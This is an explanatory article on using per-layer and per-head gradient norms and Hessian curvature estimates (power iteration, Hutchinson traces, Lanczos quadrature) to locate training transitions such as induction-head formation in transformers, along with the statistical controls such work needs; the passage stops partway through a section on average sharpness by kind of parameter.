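# Curvature and gradient statistics by layer and head: locating training transitions inside transformers

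## What a training transition is and what it means to locate one

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. During training, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. The loss mostly falls smoothly, but some abilities arrive within a short stretch of training in which the model's behaviour and internal structure change much faster than before or after. That stretch is a training transition, which many papers call a "phase change" or "phase transition". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives two examples. One is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets unseen examples right only much later. The other is the appearance of a syntactic attention pattern, within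 a short window, in models that learn to fill in masked words. In ordinary language models, the best-known case is the formation of induction heads, small mechanisms that continue a repeated pattern.

Localizing a transition means identifying the layer, head or weight matrix where it takes place, and the training steps when it happens. Researchers who already know the mechanism can write a test for it. Gradients and curvature are attractive because they don't require that knowledge. Anyone who has the weights and the loss can compute them for any part of the network, but it is much less clear whether they identify the right part.

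### The parts of a transformer

Most later work follows the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. These vectors, one per position in the text, start off the residual stream, a running sum to which every later component adds its output. A layer consists of an attention module followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, layer $\ell$ updates the stream $h$ in two steps:

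$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Information moves between positions only through attention. Each attention module contains several heads working in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$ determine where the head attends. They produce a query vector and a key vector at every position, and the dot product of a query with an earlier position's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The value weights $W_V$ and output weights $W_O$ determine what the head moves, with $W_V$ extracting information from the attended positions and $W_O$ adding it to the stream at the current position.

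Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer add their outputs together, which is a good reason to measure each head separately. Heads are somewhat less separate in newer designs. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share the same key and value weights.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Normalization steps rescale the stream before the modules use it. At the end, the output layer (or unembedding) converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

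### Gradient, Hessian and parameter block

The gradient is a vector with one slope for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss changes when that weight alone increases slightly. The gradient norm is the length of this vector. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as each weight changes. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which a small step changes the gradient only along the step. The eigenvalue for each eigenvector is the curvature in that direction. A positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upward, a negative one means it curves downward, and zero means it has no curvature. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

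A parameter block is any chosen group of weights, such as one head's query weights. A diagonal block of the Hessian pairs a parameter block with itself, and a cross block pairs two different parameter blocks.

Two weights are enough to see all of this. Take a network with one weight per layer that multiplies its input, 1, by $a$ and then by $b$, and whose correct output is also 1. With loss $L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2$,

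$$\nabla L = \begin{pmatrix} b(ab-1) \\ a(ab-1) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If training starts at $a=b=0.1$, gradient descent raises both weights together until they reach 1.

| | Loss | Slope (same for $a$ and $b$) | Each diagonal block | Cross block | Eigenvalues of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, $a=b=0.1$ | 0.49 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.98 | 0.99 and −0.97 |
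| Middle, $a=b\approx0.58$ | 0.22 | −0.38 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 and 0 |
| End, $a=b=1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 |

This is a toy training transition, with a slow start, a fast fall and a flat end. The gradient is largest midway through the fall and then vanishes, while each diagonal block rises and stays high.

In the first row, the curvature measured one weight at a time is close to zero, but the full Hessian has eigenvalues near 1 and −1, almost entirely because of the cross block. The negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction that raises $a$ and $b$ together, which leads off the plateau, and it can't be detected from either diagonal block. It also makes little sense to assign the transition to one of the weights, because the network learned their product.

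### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again. A good guess for the next token is B. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer without MLPs uses two heads to make that guess.

The first is a previous-token head, in the earlier layer. At B's position, it attends to the previous token, A, and writes to the residual stream that A came just before. The second is the induction head, in the later layer. At the second A, it forms a query from that token. Its keys carry what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B's position matches a query for A. The induction head therefore attends to B, and its value and output weights copy B, raising B's logit. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit.

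The rule works for any A and B, including randomly chosen tokens, so it is easy to test. An ordinary transformer needs two layers to implement it, because an attention score depends only on what the residual stream contains at the two positions, and before the first layer runs, B's position contains no information about the token before it.

Some of the best evidence for this account is a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Redwood's researchers replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealized ones. Exact previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule avoided about 65% of the corresponding increase, and letting it match two preceding tokens avoided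 another 10%. The textbook description is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but leaves out a fair amount about the induction head. Other designs are also possible. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of induction heads that match on position information through their queries, which would put the learning in different weights.

### What Olsson and colleagues saw

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers, from one-layer toy models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, through one training run each. Their in-context learning score compares the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th to measure how much the model gains from more context. To compute a head's prefix-matching score, they fed the model a string of 25 random tokens repeated four times and measured the share of the head's attention that went to the token an induction head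 should attend to.

In every model with more than one layer, both measurements changed abruptly in the same early window, which the paper puts at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, although its notes on the small models put it at about 1 to 3 billion. The later-token advantage rose from under 0.15 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss, to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Over the same window, prefix matching rose sharply in a subset of heads, and the training loss fell more steeply than before or after. The paper calls this change in the loss a bump, which is misleading because the loss never went up. The paper separately reports a loss spike, a sudden rise, in one six-layer model and leaves it unexplained.

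The one-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump, and gained little in-context learning. They are also a useful control for the learning rate, which was still warming up in the small models over the first 1.5 billion tokens. That warm-up overlaps the start of their window, and both gradients and curvature can respond to the learning rate. But the one-layer models went through the same warm-up without a transition, so the schedule alone can't have produced the transition in the deeper models.

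A layer's depth is little help in locating a transition. In the small attention-only models, the induction heads formed in the last layer. In five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they were more often in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most were in the first half of the network. Olsson and colleagues supposed that the transition must correspond to "some very large feature in the loss landscape of transformers", but they did not measure one.

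### Three things "where" can mean

Locating a training transition can mean finding when the change happens, which parts of the model change, or which parts cause the change. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Timing is the easiest to establish, given enough snapshots. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, so dozens fall inside the window. For the large models they saved only 14 or 15, doubling the number of steps each time, and a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans just one doubling. Snapshots that sparse can show that several things changed in the same period, but not which changed first. The window's boundaries also depend on the measure used. Olsson and colleagues set them from the rate of change of the in-context learning score, and a different behavioural measure might have shifted them.

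A head-level test like prefix matching directly shows which heads change, but only in the behaviour it tests. A previous-token head, which makes up half the circuit, attends to the preceding token whatever that token is, so there is no reason to expect it to score well on prefix matching. The paper has a separate score for previous-token attention. Parts of the model can also change during a transition without having anything to do with it.

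It is harder to establish what caused an ability to appear. The usual experiment is ablation, which means removing a head from the trained model and seeing what gets worse. In the small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. This is strong evidence about what the heads do but weaker evidence about how the ability arose, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. Showing that the circuit's formation produced the ability requires intervening in training, which Olsson and colleagues did by altering the architecture. They also raise the possibility of a common cause, since the network may be learning during the transition how to combine heads across layers in general, with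 induction heads as one of several results.

The paper's data give a good reason for caution when inferring cause from ablation. In the six-layer attention-only model, one head that was not an induction head developed in the second half of training, well after the transition. Removing it nevertheless changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the transition. The paper lists the head as an unexplained curiosity.

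A component's importance can also depend on the checkpoint and on which of its paths through the network is tested. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small transformer on a task that required it to use labelled examples in its context. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, then jumped to 99.99% as the induction circuit formed. The researchers cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output but let those heads continue to feed the second layer. At the end of training, the cut lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although the same path had helped lower the loss earlier in training.

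### What a good localizing statistic would have to do

A gradient or curvature statistic locates a training transition if it changes when the transition happens, in the layers or heads where it happens, and does not change elsewhere.

The signal that marks when a transition happens depends on the statistic. The two-weight example suggests a pulse in the gradient norm and a lasting rise in a block's curvature, so a researcher who expects one shape may miss the other. Locating the induction transition within the model means finding both the previous-token head and the induction head. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have 12 heads per layer, so in a two-layer model a researcher has to use the statistic to identify a handful of heads out of 24.

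The condition most likely to fail is that the statistic stays still elsewhere, both in other heads and at other moments. Besides prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues computed a score directly from the query and key weights, designed to detect matching through a previous-token head. In the small models that score has a kink at about 5 billion tokens, after the transition, because the training schedule reduced weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero) at that point. If a measure designed for induction changes with the training schedule, a general-purpose one like sharpness probably will too. The one-layer models provide a second check, because they don't form induction heads and any change in a statistic there must have another cause.

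Another problem is choosing the statistic after seeing the answer. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all evidence linking internal changes to later behaviour is retrospective: researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and compute that measure on saved checkpoints. A network has many blocks and each block has many possible statistics, so some will jump in any given window by chance. A fairer test would fix the statistic and the expected shape in advance, then see which heads it picks in a new training run before anyone has looked at their attention patterns.

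## Measuring the curvature and gradient of one part of a network

This kind of test needs a measurement for every head at every checkpoint. One ordinary backward pass per checkpoint is enough to get the gradients, and each head's gradient norm uses only the entries for that head's weights.

The main difficulty is sampling noise. Researchers estimate the gradient from a minibatch, a small sample of the training text, and the noise makes the estimate longer on average than the true gradient. Late in training, when the true gradient is small, a head's measured gradient norm may be mostly noise. One remedy is to compute the gradient on two independent minibatches and take the dot product of the two estimates, which on average equals the squared norm of the true gradient.

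Curvature takes more work because the Hessian is too large to store. A single 4096 × 4096 attention matrix has about 17 million weights, so its diagonal block of the Hessian alone has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

Every method below relies on the Hessian-vector product $Hv$, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in a chosen direction $v$. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, which introduced a software library for such measurements, derive it in one line. With $\theta$ for the weights and $g$ for the gradient,

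$$\frac{\partial (g^\top v)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial g^\top}{\partial \theta}\,v + g^\top \frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta} = Hv .$$

The second term vanishes because $v$ doesn't depend on the weights. In practice, a researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates the resulting number. This takes about as much compute as two backward passes.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use an approximation that needs only ordinary gradients, which makes it practical for models split across many processors:

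$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon v)-g(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If the step size $\varepsilon$ is too large, the gradient no longer changes linearly over the step, and if it is too small, rounding error swamps the difference between the gradients. On Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, Granziol and Juarev found clear isolated eigenvalues only for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Their theory instead suggests $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ for 32-bit arithmetic, so it is worth testing several values on the model being studied.

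The exact method uses Hessian-vector products, which FlashAttention, a fast attention routine, did not support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore had to replace it with a plain implementation of attention in *Why Transformers Need Adam*.

### Restricting the product to one block

To measure the diagonal block $H_{bb}$ of a parameter block $b$:

1. Set every entry of $v$ outside the block to zero.
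2. Compute $Hv$ through the whole network.
3. Keep only the entries of the result that belong to the block.

The reason for the first step is clear from the block's part of an unrestricted product:

$$(Hv)_b = H_{bb}v_b + \sum_{c\neq b} H_{bc}v_c .$$

Zeroing $v$ elsewhere removes the sum, which comes from the cross blocks. Granziol and Juarev measured the effect of this step in Qwen-0.6B, a small language model, treating each of its 28 layers as a block. For a random $v$, the results with and without zeroing had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a relative difference of 0.94. Part of this gap is expected because nearly all of a random $v$ lies outside any one layer, but a researcher who skips the zeroing will mostly be measuring other layers.

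The restricted curvature has a definite meaning. It is the curvature of the loss when every weight outside the block stays fixed:

$$L(\theta_b+\delta) \approx L(\theta_b) + g_b^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_{bb}\,\delta .$$

Training changes all the weights together, but a head's diagonal block describes what would happen if only that head learned. This is a serious limitation for a circuit made of two heads.

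### Cutting one head out of a shared matrix

Each block that Zhang and colleagues studied is a whole matrix, such as all the query weights in a layer. Measuring a single head requires a mask that selects only part of a matrix, because most software stores a layer's heads together.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, for example, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions. One 768 × 2304 matrix in each layer stores the query, key and value weights of all 12 heads, with the queries in the first 768 columns, the keys in the next 768 and the values in the last 768. The first head's query weights are columns 1–64, its key weights are columns 769–832 and its value weights are columns 1537–1600. Its output weights are rows 1–64 of a separate 768 × 768 matrix. The head has 196,608 weights, excluding biases. The mask for $v$ is 1 at the positions of these weights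 and 0 everywhere else.

Other implementations arrange the columns differently. The Pythia models store each head's queries, keys and values side by side, so a mask written for GPT-2 would select a mixture of heads without producing an error. To check a mask quickly, one can zero the weights it selects in a copy of the model and confirm that only the intended head's output disappears. Heads in grouped-query attention share some weights, so no mask can fully separate them.

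The measured curvature also depends on whether the block is a whole head or one of its matrices. A whole-head block includes the curvature between its queries and keys, which separate blocks leave out.

### Power iteration for the top eigenvalue

Power iteration finds a block's sharpness by repeated multiplication:

1. Start with a random vector $v$ of length 1 inside the block.
2. Compute $H_{bb}v$ and rescale the result to length 1.
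3. Repeat, using the result as the new $v$, until the estimate $v^\top H_{bb}v$ stops changing.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. The error in direction shrinks each round by the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest.

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, so it can converge to a negative one. It can also be very slow when the largest positive and negative eigenvalues are close in absolute value. At the start of the two-weight example, the full Hessian's eigenvalues are 0.99 and −0.97, and power iteration would need about 225 rounds to reduce the error a hundredfold. Such slow convergence is a realistic concern early in training, because Zhang and colleagues found that the spectra of the transformers they examined were roughly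 symmetric around zero at initialization. Most of the negative eigenvalues disappeared as training went on.

One way around it is to add a constant to every eigenvalue, large enough to make them all positive, and subtract it from the result. Subtracting a large constant first finds the most negative eigenvalue instead, which is useful because, in the two-weight example, its direction led off the plateau.

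### Hutchinson's estimate of the trace

The trace of a block is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues. Hutchinson's method estimates it from random vectors:

1. Fill $v$ with random signs, +1 or −1, inside the block and zeros elsewhere.
2. Compute $v^\top H v$.
3. Repeat with new signs and average.

The method works because products of different entries of $v$ average to zero, while each squared entry is exactly 1, so only the diagonal remains. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution also give the right average, but *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), which applies the method to single weight matrices, notes that random signs give a less noisy estimate when the matrix is close to diagonal.

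Yao and colleagues gave an early example of a trace restricted to part of a network. They split ResNets, which are image-recognition networks, into three stages and removed batch normalization, which rescales activations, from one stage at a time. In a 32-layer network, removing it from the last stage raised the trace fastest and reduced accuracy the most. So restricted traces can respond to a local change, although here the researchers had made the change themselves.

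Traces have an advantage when there are many heads to scan, because one product $Hv$ gives an estimate for every head. If $v$ has random signs across the whole network, the dot product of a head's part of $v$ and its part of $Hv$ averages to the trace of that head's block, because the cross-block terms average to zero. These terms still add noise to each estimate. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) describes another way to reduce computation, which is to compute $v^\top Hv$ for several layers separately in one forward pass.

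The weakness of the trace is that positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel. At the start of the two-weight example, the trace is 0.02 even though the eigenvalues are close to 1 and −1.

### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature for the whole spectrum

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates how all of a block's eigenvalues are distributed, without computing them individually. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe:

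1. Choose a random vector $q_1$ of length 1 inside the block.
2. Compute $H_{bb}q_1$ and record its dot product with $q_1$, called $\alpha_1$. Subtract the part that lies along $q_1$, record the length of the remainder as $\beta_2$, and rescale it to length 1. This is $q_2$.
3. Continue for $m$ rounds, each time subtracting the parts along the current and previous vectors.
4. Put the $\alpha$ values on the diagonal of a small $m \times m$ matrix and the $\beta$ values next to the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere.
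5. Compute the small matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue marks a location in the block's spectrum, and the squared first entry of its eigenvector gives the share of the spectrum near that location.
6. Blur the points into a smooth curve, repeat from other random vectors and average the curves.

The outermost eigenvalues usually become accurate first, so the method gives both the most positive and the most negative curvature. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) explain that a handful of starting vectors can be enough as long as the estimates from individual vectors stay close to their average, which tends to happen in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues used 10 starting vectors and 100 rounds, and their estimate closely matched the exact spectrum on a GPT model with only 75,000 parameters.

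Rounding error gradually makes the vectors less perpendicular, which can produce false extra copies of an eigenvalue, called "ghosts". The standard fix is to subtract from each new vector its overlap with all the earlier ones, which requires keeping them all in memory.

### Two ways to locate the sharpest curvature

A block's largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the full Hessian's. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is the maximum of $v^\top Hv$ over all vectors of length 1, and the block's is the maximum over only those that are zero outside the block. The network is therefore at least as sharp as its sharpest head, and it may be sharp even if none of its heads are.

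If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the full sharpness also can't exceed the sum of the blocks' sharpnesses. The two-weight example exceeds this limit at the start, where the sum is 0.02 and the full sharpness is 0.99, and reaches it exactly at the end. So if the full sharpness exceeds the sum, some negative curvature must involve several blocks.

The other way to locate curvature starts from the whole network. Let $u$ be the top eigenvector of the full Hessian, with length 1 and eigenvalue $\lambda$. The share of block $b$ is $s_b = \lVert u_b\rVert^2$, the squared length of the eigenvector's part in that block, and the shares of all blocks add up to 1. Multiplying the block's part of $Hu = \lambda u$ by $u_b$ gives

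$$\lambda s_b = u_b^\top H_{bb}u_b + \sum_{c\neq b} u_b^\top H_{bc}u_c .$$

The first term on the right is the block's own curvature, and the sum is the contribution from cross blocks. At the start of the two-weight example, each weight has a share of one half, so $\lambda s_b$ is 0.495, of which 0.49 comes from the cross block. The shares therefore include joint curvature that the diagonal blocks leave out.

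A head's share of the network's top eigenvector can be misleading. Suppose two heads don't interact, and their blocks have top eigenvalues of 10 and 9. If 10 is the largest eigenvalue in the network, the first head gets the entire share and the second gets none, but a small change in either eigenvalue can reverse this. Adding up the shares over several top eigenvectors makes such a reversal less likely. The share also depends on size. A GPT-2 head has about 0.16% of the model's weights, so it would get about that share of a random direction, while a large embedding matrix could get a large share just because of its size.

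Block sharpness and share are most useful together. A rise in both suggests a change within the head, while a rise in share alone may mean that the head's connection to other parts of the network has changed.

### Following the top eigenvector through training

In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed for power iteration enough to run it during training. Their estimator uses a warm start, which means it begins each search from the top eigenvector found at the previous training step. A random vector in $d$ dimensions typically has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with the top eigenvector, so a search with a random start needs most of its early rounds just to find roughly the right direction.

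To see how fast that direction changes, they computed the exact Hessian of a four-layer transformer at every step. The top eigenvector typically turned by less than 0.1 radians, about 5.7 degrees, between one step and the next, with a few larger jumps. That is close enough to be useful immediately. If a vector is at angle $\alpha$ to the top eigenvector, the estimated eigenvalue is too low by at most

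$$(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\sin^2\alpha ,$$

which at 0.1 radians is 1% of the distance between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The paper's own version uses the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, which is too small to be an upper bound.

On the same kind of model, Ramasinghe and colleagues compared the estimates with the exact value after 5 and after 20 iterations. Estimates from a warm start were already accurate after about 5 iterations. Those from a random start had larger errors even after 20 or more, and were occasionally far off. The team then used five warm-started iterations per step to track models with up to 3 billion parameters.

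These tests covered whole networks. The same procedure works for a single head if each product is restricted to the head's block, but the head's top eigenvector may turn faster than the whole network's, particularly when the head's top two eigenvalues are close. The jumps are another reason for care, since the eigenvector's direction might change quickly during a training transition.

Saved checkpoints are further apart than single steps, so the eigenvector can turn further between them. If it turned 0.1 radians in an unrelated direction at each of 50 steps, the total turn would be about 39 degrees. If it kept turning the same way, it would be perpendicular to the original after about 16 steps. An old eigenvector will often still be a better starting point than a random vector, but five iterations may no longer be enough. Comparing the result with that of a longer run at a few checkpoints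 would show whether more iterations are needed.

When checkpoints are far apart, a pulse in the gradient norm can fall entirely between two of them. A lasting rise in curvature will still be visible at later checkpoints, but it will be hard to tell when it began.

### Raw and preconditioned curvature

Most transformers train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of those divisors, the curvature relevant to Adam's stability is that of the preconditioned Hessian,

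$$G = P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}.$$

For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, training becomes unstable along the sharpest direction when the raw sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. For Adam with its usual momentum setting, Ramasinghe and colleagues give a threshold of about $38/\eta$ for the preconditioned sharpness. Because $P$ is diagonal, restricting $G$ to a head requires only that head's divisors. The eigenvalue bound still holds, so if one head's preconditioned sharpness exceeds the threshold, the whole network's does too.

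Raw curvature is easier to interpret than preconditioned curvature when locating a transition. The preconditioned value can rise just because a head's gradients have become smaller, and it responds late because Adam's running measure of gradient size typically covers the last 1,000 steps at its default setting. Computing it requires the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights. Raw curvature does not account for how far the optimizer moves each weight, so it is the wrong choice for explaining instability. Both values depend on the scale of the weights.

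### Noise and cost

Averaging sharpness measurements from separate minibatches gives too high a value, because each top eigenvector partly fits the noise in its own minibatch. It is better to average the Hessian-vector products over all the minibatches before each rescaling. Averaging trace measurements from separate minibatches does not introduce this bias.

The text should stay the same at every checkpoint, so that any change in the statistic comes from the weights. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) compares the curvature of trained models on a fixed set of held-out minibatches, and the same method suits checkpoints. Granziol and Juarev found that using 30 times as much text hardly changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, which suggests that a small sample may be enough for a whole network. But a small sample might contain little repeated text, which is where an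 induction head mainly helps. The text may therefore need to be chosen deliberately, as it is for the refined local learning coefficient, a sampling-based alternative to the Hessian.

Noise may explain the result of Granziol and Juarev's other test of cross blocks. In a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the restricted and unrestricted products had a cosine similarity of 0.004 and a relative difference of 1.21, which they read as strong coupling between layers. But with a random $v$, the cross-block terms should on average neither reinforce nor cancel the block's own term, so the relative difference should be at most about 1. A value clearly above that, together with almost no similarity, looks more like noise in the products. The Qwen-0.6B figures don't have this problem. One possible source of the noise is that the coding model stayed in training mode, which leaves on any dropout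 (random switching-off of units). Zhang and colleagues removed all such randomness before measuring.

Computing time limits these measurements. Zhang and colleagues estimated that one Hessian-vector product for GPT-2 over all 9 billion training tokens would take about nine days on eight A100 GPUs. They instead used 245,760 tokens and measured only some blocks, which still took about a week on one A100. Scanning GPT-2's 144 heads at 100 checkpoints, with 20 products for each head at each checkpoint, would take 288,000 products. Using Zhang and colleagues' full Lanczos settings would raise that to 14.4 million.

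They also tried a version that needs much less computation, with one starting vector, 10 rounds, half the blocks and a smaller batch. It took 20 seconds on BERT, an older language model, and gave 99 for their measure of how much the blocks' spectra differ, compared with 53 from the full method. That is accurate enough to distinguish BERT from a ResNet, whose value was below 1, but not to detect a modest change in one head.

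### False alarms and controls

Scanning 144 heads at 100 checkpoints gives 14,400 measurements, so a threshold that normal variation crosses 1% of the time would produce about 144 false alarms. A stricter approach is to find the largest jump that any head makes during a period with no known transition, and count only larger jumps. That period should have the same checkpoint spacing and a similar learning rate as the period being scanned.

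A two-layer model with 24 heads has 276 possible pairs of heads, so a statistic that ranked heads at random would have a 1 in 276 chance of placing the previous-token head and the induction head above all the others. Such a ranking is good evidence if the researcher chose the statistic beforehand. If the researcher tried 20 unrelated statistics, the chance that at least one would produce this ranking by luck is about 7%.

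The other heads in the same layer are the easiest control. A change in the learning rate or weight decay tends to affect them all, so subtracting the layer's median from each head removes much of that shared effect. This subtraction can hide a real change if half the layer's heads take part in the transition, so the original values are worth keeping.

Retraining from other random seeds tests whether the result repeats. The induction head will usually have a different number in each run and may form at a different step. Prefix matching can identify the head after training, and the statistic should have risen in that head when it formed. If the statistic rises in the same head number in every run, regardless of what that head does, something else is producing the signal.

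Training a one-layer model on the same text with the same schedule can help identify jumps that come from the schedule or from something simpler that both models learn. This control is incomplete because a one-layer model has no counterpart to the second layer, where the induction head forms. A two-layer model trained on text with few useful repetitions would provide that comparison, but changing the text can also change the curvature.

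## Differences in curvature and gradient size between kinds of parameters

In the transformers that researchers have measured, embedding, attention, MLP and normalization weights differ widely in curvature, and their gradients also differ in size. If we measured every block at one checkpoint without controls, which block had the highest curvature would probably depend on the kind of parameters it contains, not on any training transition.

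### Whole-network spectra and block spectra

Zhang and colleagues found the differences in curvature in 2024, while trying to explain why some optimizers perform poorly on transformers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, while Adam in effect gives each weight its own. SGD trains convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, about as well as Adam, but it does much worse on transformers.

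They first looked for the reason in the spectrum of the full Hessian. They compared two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, with several transformers, including GPT-2, and found nothing that separated the two groups. In both groups, the spectrum started out symmetric and became a bulk of eigenvalues with a few outliers.

They then estimated the spectrum of each diagonal block, one weight matrix at a time. In VGG16, the spectra of different layers looked alike. In BERT, the embedding, attention and MLP spectra had clearly different shapes, even though they had divided each spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue before plotting. So BERT's blocks differ in more than the overall size of their curvature.

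A small example from the same paper illustrates how a full spectrum can hide such differences. Zhang and colleagues built two artificial Hessians, each with three diagonal blocks and no cross blocks, and gave the blocks these eigenvalues:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4998, 4999, 5000 |
| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4998 | 2, 100, 4999 | 3, 101, 5000 |

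Both Hessians have the same full spectrum of nine eigenvalues, yet Adam was much faster than gradient descent when the blocks differed and about equally fast when they were similar. The example shows that a full spectrum can reveal a curvature of 5000 somewhere in the network without showing which block it is in.

### The distance between two spectra

To measure how much the blocks' spectra differ, Zhang and colleagues averaged what they call the Jensen-Shannon distance over all pairs of blocks. They did this before training, except for GPT-2, which was already pretrained.

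| Network | Average distance between block spectra |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 and VGG16 (convolutional) | about 0.1 each |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 18.84 |
| MLP-Mixer (an image network without attention) | 34.90 |
| BERT | 53.38 |
| GPT-2, from scratch | 83.23 |
| ViT-base (a transformer for images) | 286.41 |

MLP-Mixer's value is high even though it has no attention, so attention can't be the only source of these differences.

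The size of the numbers is puzzling. In its standard form, the Jensen-Shannon distance treats each spectrum as a probability distribution, with $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the shares of the two blocks' eigenvalues that lie near $x$. With $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$ for their average, the distance is

$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}}\,.$$

Identical spectra have a distance of 0. If two spectra don't overlap at all, $m$ is half of $p$ wherever $p$ is above zero, and half of $q$ wherever $q$ is above zero. Every logarithm is then 1, and so is the distance. This is the maximum, so spectra that don't overlap have the same distance whether the eigenvalues of the two blocks differ by a factor of ten or of ten thousand.

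Values like 83 and 286 therefore can't be standard Jensen-Shannon distances. Zhang and colleagues don't give their formula or explain why the values exceed 1. They may have added up the smoothed spectra over a grid of points without first rescaling each spectrum to sum to 1. A curve with an area of 1, sampled every 0.001, has values that add up to about 1,000, which would inflate the sums in the formula by the same factor. If this guess is right, the results depend on the grid spacing as well as on the networks.

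The contrast between convolutional networks and transformers is probably real, since it is very large and also appeared when Zhang and colleagues used their quicker method. The ranking among the transformers is less reliable. The quicker method nearly doubled BERT's value, and the paper has no error bars because repeating the experiments would have taken too much computation. The averages also cover different sets of blocks, since the team measured only some of the layers in GPT-2 and ViT-base and left out BERT's normalization weights.

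### How the differences change with training

The block spectra seem to become more alike as a network learns. The measured difference between them in pretrained GPT-2 is less than a quarter of that in untrained GPT-2. But Zhang and colleagues measured the untrained model on web text and the pretrained one on the instruction data they were using to fine-tune it, so the change in text may account for some of the drop.

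Their results for ViT-base are better evidence because they followed one model through training on the same images. Its block spectra also moved closer together. When they switched the half-trained model from Adam to SGD, SGD did better than it had from scratch. That fits their explanation, though a half-trained network may be easier for SGD for other reasons. They have evidence from only two models, so they only hypothesize that the differences shrink in transformers in general.

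If the hypothesis is right, block spectra change relative to one another during ordinary training, so some blocks will appear to be changing even when no training transition is happening.

### Average sharpness by kind of parameter

Zhang and colleagues established that blocks differ but not which kinds of parameters have more curvature. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, worked out an ordering in GPT-2 and in LLaMA, a family of open language models. Their "average sharpness" is not the largest eigenvalue. For a kind of parameter $b$ with $n_b$ weights across all layers, it is

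$$S(b)=\frac{B\,\lVert \nabla_b \hat L_B\rVert^2}{n_b},$$

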